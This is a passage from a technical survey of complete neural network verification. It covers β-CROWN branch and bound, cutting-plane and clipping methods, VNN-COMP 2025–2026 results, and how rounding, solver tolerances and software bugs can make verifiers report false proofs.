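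β-CROWN's bound with the best multipliers is the dual of this linear program. If the case contains any inputs, strong duality makes the bound equal to the true maximum. The tool then either proves the case or has an input whose output exceeds the threshold. This input is a real counterexample, since it satisfies the split constraints and the network treats it exactly as the case assumes. If the case contains no inputs, the dual has no finite optimum, and increasing the multipliers pushes the upper bound below any threshold. The tool can then discard the case. ∎

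In practice, gradient steps may stop before they reach the best multipliers, so a tool may still need an LP solver for some fully split cases. Plain CROWN needs an LP solver to recognize empty cases, so Wang and colleagues don't count CROWN with branching alone as a complete verifier.

Branching is useful even if it doesn't finish, because the worst bound among the remaining cases holds for the whole input set. On an MNIST network trained against attacks, CROWN alone verified 1% of images. β-CROWN with branching verified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds, close to the 76.5% on which attacks failed. A semidefinite relaxation much tighter than CROWN verified only 43.4% and took over 20 hours per image.

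### A few hard programs or many cheap cases

A MILP solver also uses branch and bound, but spends much longer on each case. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* compares several ways of dividing the effort on 100 problems for a small CIFAR-10 network. The limit was one hour per problem, and timeouts count as 3,600 seconds in the averages:

| Method | Bounds in each case | Average cases | Average seconds | Timeouts |
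| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSR | LP solver | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| α-CROWN + MIP | MILP solver | 8,523 | 336 | 3% |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | GPU, with cutting planes | 2,581 | 4 | 0% |

β-CROWN processed about 1,760 cases per second and the MILP solver about 25. Three timeouts account for 108 of β-CROWN's 118 seconds. On the 97 problems it finished, it took about 10 seconds on average, compared with about 235 for the MILP solver on the 97 that it finished.

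The GPU's advantage usually grows with the size of the network. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified 46.5% of images and α-CROWN + MIP only 27%. But on a wider version of the small network, the MILP solver finished all 100 problems while β-CROWN timed out on two. MILP solvers add strong cutting planes before they branch, so they sometimes need hardly any branching to solve a problem that a GPU verifier fails to solve.

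### When the number of cases explodes

Each split removes the error from only one ReLU. If the looseness is spread over many ReLUs, the tool may have to split most of them on every path.

For example, take n copies of the example's first layer, each with its own inputs, and add up all their post-activations. The true maximum is 2n, and the triangle relaxation gives 3n. Suppose the property is that the sum is at most 2n + 0.1. A single unresolved copy adds 1 to the bound, so branching must cover every combination of the copies' three cases, 3^n in total. Ten copies need 59,049 cases, which take about half a minute at 1,760 cases per second. Twenty copies need 3.5 billion, which take 23 days.

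Trained networks are rarely this bad, but the verifier still runs out of time on some. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for verification, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% of those for one wide CIFAR-10 network. The fully connected MNIST networks in the previous section were harder still, but Hybrid MILP made progress on them by tightening the hidden-layer bounds.

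### Cutting planes

In the example with n copies, the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2 holds for every copy. Adding it to the relaxation gives the exact maximum of 2n at the root, so the tool doesn't need to split anything.

GCP-CROWN lets a GPU verifier use such inequalities. A cut can combine pre-activations, post-activations and the relaxed binary variables δ from any layers:

h·z + g·a + q·δ ≤ d

The tool gives each cut a nonnegative multiplier and tunes it by gradient steps, as it does for a split. The variables δ don't appear in ordinary CROWN, so GCP-CROWN derives its substitution rule from the dual of the LP relaxation.

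The cuts come from a MILP solver that runs on the CPU with its own branching turned off. Meanwhile, the GPU starts branching and adds new cuts as the solver finds them. It handles the easiest cases first, so the hardest are left until the cuts are stronger. On the 30-problem oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN verified 23 problems, compared with 15 for α-CROWN + MIP and 11 for the best tools in the 2021 competition.

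MILP solvers may find no useful cuts in time on large networks. BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, introduced, obtains cuts from the search itself. If the tool has proved the case z1 ≤ 0, z3 ≤ 0, then no counterexample has both neurons off, so it can require:

δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1

In general, if a proved case has the neurons in Z⁺ on and those in Z⁻ off, the cut is:

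Σ δi over Z⁺ − Σ δi over Z⁻ ≤ |Z⁺| − 1

The network can violate this inequality, but only at inputs that the tool has already proved safe. Such cuts help the tool decide whether a counterexample exists, but bounds computed with them may not hold over the whole input set.

On its own, a cut like this doesn't help elsewhere in the same search tree, because every other case differs from the proved one in at least one split. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least and checking whether the proof still works. A shorter cut rules out more combinations. BICCOS also grows several small trees with different splits before the main search, since a cut from one tree can help in another.

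In the example network, proving the case z1 ≤ 0 gives the cut δ1 ≥ 1. A second tree might split z2 first. The case z2 ≤ 0 is easy to prove. In the case z2 ≥ 0, the bound on a1 + a2 would be 3 without the cut, but the cut forces a1 = z1. The sum is then 2x1, which is at most 2, so the tool doesn't have to split z1 again.

### Clip-and-Verify

Branching verifiers usually compute the hidden-layer bounds once, at the root, and reuse them in every case. Updating them for each case would make the triangles smaller, but it would take longer because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. *Clip-and-Verify*, from December 2025, gives an example with three hidden layers where recomputing the bounds takes 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for its own method.

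The method reuses linear functions that CROWN has computed. If a case requires z ≥ 0 and CROWN gives the bound z ≤ U(x), then every input in the case satisfies U(x) ≥ 0. The output bound gives a similar constraint, because the tool can ignore inputs for which that bound already proves the property.

Relaxed clipping uses these constraints to shrink the input box. For a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0 with gi > 0, and inputs with centers cj and half-widths rj, the new upper limit on xi is the smaller of the old limit and:

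(−h − Σj≠i (gjcj − |gj|rj)) / gi

If gi is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. The tool then evaluates the hidden neurons' existing linear bounds over the smaller box.

Clipping can verify the example network without any splits. At the root, CROWN gives v ≤ x1 − 0.5, which proves y ≤ 0.1 wherever x1 ≤ 0.6. This leaves only the inputs with x1 between 0.6 and 1, a fifth of the square. On this smaller box, z1 and z2 both lie in [−0.4, 2], and new CROWN bounds give a1 + a2 ≤ 2.34. That makes v negative, so the property holds there too.

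A box can't represent every constraint. The inputs with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 fill half the square, but the smallest box around them is the whole square. Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and optimizes each neuron's linear bound over the part of the box that satisfies it. The tool finds the multiplier exactly by sorting when there is one constraint, and adjusts one multiplier at a time when there are several. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for an LP solver limited to ten iterations.

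On three benchmarks where the tool splits the input box, complete clipping always reduced the number of cases, but it didn't always save time:

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Seconds, no clipping | Seconds, relaxed clipping | Seconds, complete clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lsnc (control) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 150 | 169 |
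| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

The times for relaxed clipping include a change that clips each half of a box after splitting it. On lsnc, cutting the number of cases by 96% reduced the time by only 27%, and on nn4sys, complete clipping nearly doubled the time. Tighter bounds helped more on a hard stability proof for a quadrotor controller, where α,β-CROWN finished in 29 hours with complete clipping but did not finish within three days with relaxed clipping or no clipping.

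With ReLU splits, clipping and cuts work well together. These are the numbers of properties verified on the same hardware, with an upper limit in the last column:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
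| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped more on the small oval22 networks, and clipping helped more on the large CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks. Even with both, 37 CIFAR-100 properties remained undecided.

### GEAR and general nonlinear programs

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to optimization problems that need not involve neural networks. The objectives and constraints can contain products, quotients, logarithms and trigonometric functions. GEAR bounds all of these by linear functions, uses multipliers to include the constraints in the bound on the objective, clips the input box and splits what remains.

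Optimization is harder than verification in that an optimizer must also find a good solution that satisfies every constraint, while a verifier compares its bounds with a fixed threshold. A standard verification pipeline solved none of the 505 test problems, so GEAR adds a separate GPU search for solutions. GEAR solved 421 of the problems within 180 seconds each, compared with 401 for Gurobi, the best of six established global solvers. However, GEAR was much slower on easy problems and solved none with more than 1,000 variables.

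### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP tests these tools on problems that researchers submit. The scoring was the same in both years. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Tools get no bonus for speed. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its problems, and the rules cap the total at six hours per benchmark. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, with an average limit of 141 seconds per problem. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost.

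Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven ranked tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. It won again in 2026:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 (regular track) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 |
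| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines α-CROWN-style bounds, MILP solving and branching on a GPU.

These results show that fast bounds with branching work well under short time limits, which leave little time for computing exact hulls on large networks. The scores don't measure how tight a tool's bounds are, because a proof earns 10 points whether it uses one tight bound or many loose ones, and a counterexample doesn't require bounds.

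One criticism is that many of the problems are too easy. To test this, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, entered SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. He argues that a benchmark it can almost completely solve is of little use for measuring further progress. In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. So the counterexamples were mostly easy, but most of the proofs seem to have needed more than a single round of bounds. SuperSimple may have missed some easy proofs, because it ran without a GPU and has results for only 17 benchmarks.

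The problems may also be too easy to separate the best tools. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them, only 56 problems more than Vibecheck. The participating teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, which may favor problems their tools can already handle. For 2026, Kaulen proposed a harder benchmark with 60 problems from the six classifiers described earlier. He chose 18 of the 60 from problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

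## Checking that the bounds and the result are sound

The proof that loose bounds leave the reachable set unchanged works only if the bounds are sound. Bounds that are too narrow can make a verifier "prove" a false property, while excess width slows verification or leaves a property undecided.

### What a narrow bound does

Suppose a mistake gives z1 in the example network the upper bound 1.9 instead of 2. For any input with x1 + x2 > 1.9, the exact encoding then requires both a1 ≥ z1 > 1.9 and a1 ≤ 1.9. No value of a1 satisfies both, so the encoding excludes these inputs. They form a triangle near (1, 1) that covers 1/800 of the square.

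The original property, y ≤ 0.1, is still true, so the mistake does no harm there. But consider the property a1 ≤ 1.95, which is false because the input (1, 1) gives a1 = 2:

| Upper bound used for z1 | Largest a1, exact encoding | Upper bound on a1, CROWN | Is a1 ≤ 1.95 "proved"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 (too narrow) | 1.9 | 1.949 | Yes, wrongly |
| 2 (exact) | 2 | 2 | No |
| 2.1 (loose) | 2 | 2.049 | No |

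CROWN fails too, because its upper line now passes below the ReLU at z1 = 2.

The error can be worse on a smaller input set. If x1 and x2 both lie between 0.96 and 1, every input is in the missing triangle. The encoding then has no solutions, so a verifier that searches it for counterexamples would report any property as proved, even a false one.

If the computed bounds wrongly put an unstable neuron at or below zero, the tool sets a = 0. The encoding still includes every input, but it gives some of them the wrong output.

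### Rounding

Computers store most real numbers only approximately, with about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. They round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) gives the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), which produce different results.

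CROWN adds up many products for each coefficient, and a GPU normally rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. An upper bound can therefore be slightly below the true maximum. Tsao and Talbot point out that PyTorch, the library behind many GPU verifiers, doesn't let users control the direction of rounding.

These errors are usually tiny, but they matter when a property only just holds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They adjusted 64 test images until the verifier only just certified them, then ran each network with five standard implementations of its convolutions. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an allowed image that the network classified differently when run, although the verifier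 had ruled this out.

CROWN certified none of the 32 adjusted MNIST images because its loose bounds happened to provide a safety margin. That margin isn't reliable, since Jia and Rinard made CROWN certify false claims too when they could also design the network.

### Solver tolerances and large constants

A mixed-integer solver accepts small constraint violations, typically up to about 10^−6, and treats a binary variable as 0 if it is within about 10^−5 of 0. Large constants magnify the effect of these tolerances. If δ = 10^−5 counts as 0, the constraint a ≤ uδ allows a neuron that should be off to output up to 0.00002 when u = 2, and up to 0.004 when u = 400. Tighter bounds therefore make the encoding more numerically accurate as well as faster to solve.

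This kind of error adds behavior to the encoding, so it tends to cause false counterexamples, which the user can expose by running the network on them. Rounding inside the solver is more dangerous because it can make the solver declare a solvable problem infeasible. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, found such errors in three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK) on networks with extremely large weights. They also modified an MNIST classifier to exploit the weakness, and the verifier reported counterexamples for 4.38% of test images, although all of them had one.

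Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. A relative change of up to 10^−9 did not affect the classifier's accuracy. About half of such changes disable the hidden behavior, and in a case where it survived, the verifier detected it on 98.3% of test images. This defends against one kind of manipulation but does not make the solver sound in general.

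### The verified network and the deployed one

A correct proof may still be about the wrong network. George and colleagues describe how a model can change when a user exports it from PyTorch to the format that a verifier reads. For example, the two versions may handle image padding or prepare the inputs differently, so a proof about one version may not hold for the other.

The deployed network also rounds, and its rounding varies with the hardware. In Jia and Rinard's test, the Winograd algorithm for fast convolution, which has larger rounding errors than the other four implementations, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures. Even a verifier that computed its bounds in exact real arithmetic would not prevent such failures, because the rounding errors occur in the running network. Zombori and colleagues note that parallel hardware may not always add numbers in the same order, so a full guarantee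 would have to cover every possible order.

### Programming errors

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a false proof is hard to notice if nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of Vision Transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

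*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on 26 small networks trained to contain 206 known counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Any proof of a property that has one of these counterexamples must be wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for 10 of the 20 problems on networks with average pooling, and the 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on other architectures.

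The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds, not from rounding. The library's code treated pooling windows as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed this. Because the tools share the library, comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

No verifier gave a false proof for the 137 counterexamples in plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. This is encouraging but limited evidence of soundness, because a tool that times out can't give a false proof, and α,β-CROWN proved fewer than half of the comparable problems without planted counterexamples on the convolutional networks.

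The competition now includes a version of this benchmark and another called SAT ReLU, which turns 100 logic formulas with known answers into networks, much like the 3-SAT construction described earlier. Tsao and Talbot ran nine SAT ReLU problems with the tools' attacks turned off, so that the results depended on the bounds and the search. α,β-CROWN gave two false proofs on a CPU and one on a GPU. It had made no mistakes on SAT ReLU in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver.

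Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding, which is plausible but not certain. The benchmark is unusually sensitive to rounding because a counterexample must have inputs of exactly 0 or 1.

### Ways to get a stronger guarantee

With outward rounding, a tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the real-number result. In PyRAT, this is an option that works only on a CPU and that users can turn off for speed (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). In Tsao and Talbot's test of nine problems, with a limit of five minutes each, PyRAT settled one with outward rounding. Without it, on a GPU, PyRAT settled three but got two wrong. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, uses outward rounding on a GPU. It made no mistakes but timed out on seven problems.

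Outward rounding makes the bounds sound for real arithmetic. Covering the deployed network as well requires adding its rounding errors to the bounds. If a neuron adds up n products, a standard estimate of the largest possible error is:

nη × (sum of the products' absolute values)

Here η is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. For 784 inputs whose products have absolute values that sum to 10, the error is at most about 0.0005 in single precision and 10^−12 in double precision. The estimate holds for any order of addition, but not for methods such as Winograd that rearrange the multiplications.

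It is easier to guess a safety margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor. The margin is still a sensible precaution for an ordinary network that nobody has designed to defeat the verifier.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as fractions. Some mixed-integer solvers use it, but Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow for neural networks. The verifier would also have to compute the layer bounds exactly, and the proof would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which standard libraries don't provide. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps instead, so that the running network and the verifier can compute exactly the same values. This changes the network, though, and there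 is less research on making such networks robust.

Software verifiers can also check the floating-point program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. None correctly proved more than 76 properties. CBMC, which gave the most correct answers, also reported up to 121 violations that did not exist.

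Certificates let a simpler program check the verifier's work. For an α-CROWN bound, the certificate can consist of the final slopes and the layer bounds. The checker confirms that each pair of lines encloses its ReLU and repeats the substitution, but not the search for good slopes. A branch-and-bound certificate must also show that the cases cover the whole input set, so it can become very large.

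TorchLean checks CROWN-style certificates in Lean, so users don't have to trust the solver that produced them. It can interpret the same network in real or floating-point arithmetic. Its GPU code is not verified, however, so users have to trust it when they run the network. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates for proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Tests to run

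None of the following tests proves that a tool is sound, but they catch many mistakes and show where the bounds are loose.

**Sampling can test the bounds.** The test runs the network on many allowed inputs and records the smallest and largest value of each pre-activation. A value clearly outside the bounds proves that something is wrong. An excess near 10^−6 suggests rounding, while 0.1 suggests a programming error. The true maximum lies between the largest sampled value and the upper bound, so the gap between them limits how loose the bound can be. In the example, the input (1, 0) gives v = −0.5 and CROWN's upper bound is 0.5, so the bound is at most 1 too high.

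Random samples can easily miss a small error. A thousand random inputs would have a 29% chance of missing the triangle that the false bound of 1.9 cuts off. A better test also includes corners of the input box and uses gradient steps to push individual neurons toward their extremes. The competition tool ACT has a built-in check that compares sampled runs with its bounds.

It helps to count the neurons in each layer that the bounds leave unstable. Tighter bounds cannot make a neuron stable if its samples take both signs, but if all its samples have the same sign, it may be stable, and tightening its bounds could remove a binary variable.

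One way to check the encoding is to fix its inputs to a sample and solve it. If no ReLU is relaxed, the solver should return the network's output for that sample, up to the solver's tolerance. With the false bound of 1.9, the encoding would have no solution at (1, 1).

A program that computes a neuron's minimum or maximum is feasible whenever the input set is nonempty, so an "infeasible" status indicates an error. In the final verification problem, the same status may mean that the property holds. Maximizing the output and comparing the maximum with the threshold avoids this ambiguity. If the solver stops at a time limit with a gap remaining, the tool must use the dual bound.

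Computing exact bounds for 20 randomly chosen neurons per layer and comparing them with the CROWN bounds gives an estimate of how loose those are for the layer. This takes 40 mixed-integer programs per layer, one for each neuron's minimum and one for its maximum. The programs use the earlier layers' bounds as constants, so an error in those bounds can make the new results wrong too. It is therefore best to check the earlier bounds against samples first.

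If rerunning the verification in double precision changes a verdict, or switches a neuron between stable and unstable, rounding probably matters. Matching results are reassuring but don't prove soundness, because both runs may contain the same programming error.

You can test a verification tool by asking it to prove a false claim. To do this, you can sample an output, set the claimed upper limit slightly below it, and turn off the tool's attacks. If the tool still reports a proof, it has a serious bug.

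### Reporting the result

A verifier should report a property as proved, refuted or unknown. A refutation should include a counterexample that meets the precondition exactly and that the user has confirmed on the deployed network.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organizers evaluated each submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and allowed no tolerance on the input. If the output missed the required condition by at most 10^−4, the tool still got its points, but the organizers did not use that counterexample to penalize other tools' proofs.

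Undecided results should be counted separately from refutations. If a verifier proves 80 of 100 images robust, refutes 13 and leaves 7 undecided, the share of robust images is between 80% and 87%.

The word "exact" needs some explanation too. For the example network, a full report could read:

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Result | y ≤ 0.1 proved for all inputs in the square |
| Arithmetic | Encoding exact in real arithmetic; solver used double precision without outward rounding |
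| Bounds | Exact for z1 and z2; CROWN for v, giving [−2.5, 0.5] |
| Relaxed ReLUs | None of 3 |
| Time limits | None reached; final gap 0 |
| Deployed network | Rounding errors not covered |

If the tool had relaxed the last ReLU, the correct result would be "unknown", with 1/3 reported as a sound upper bound on y.
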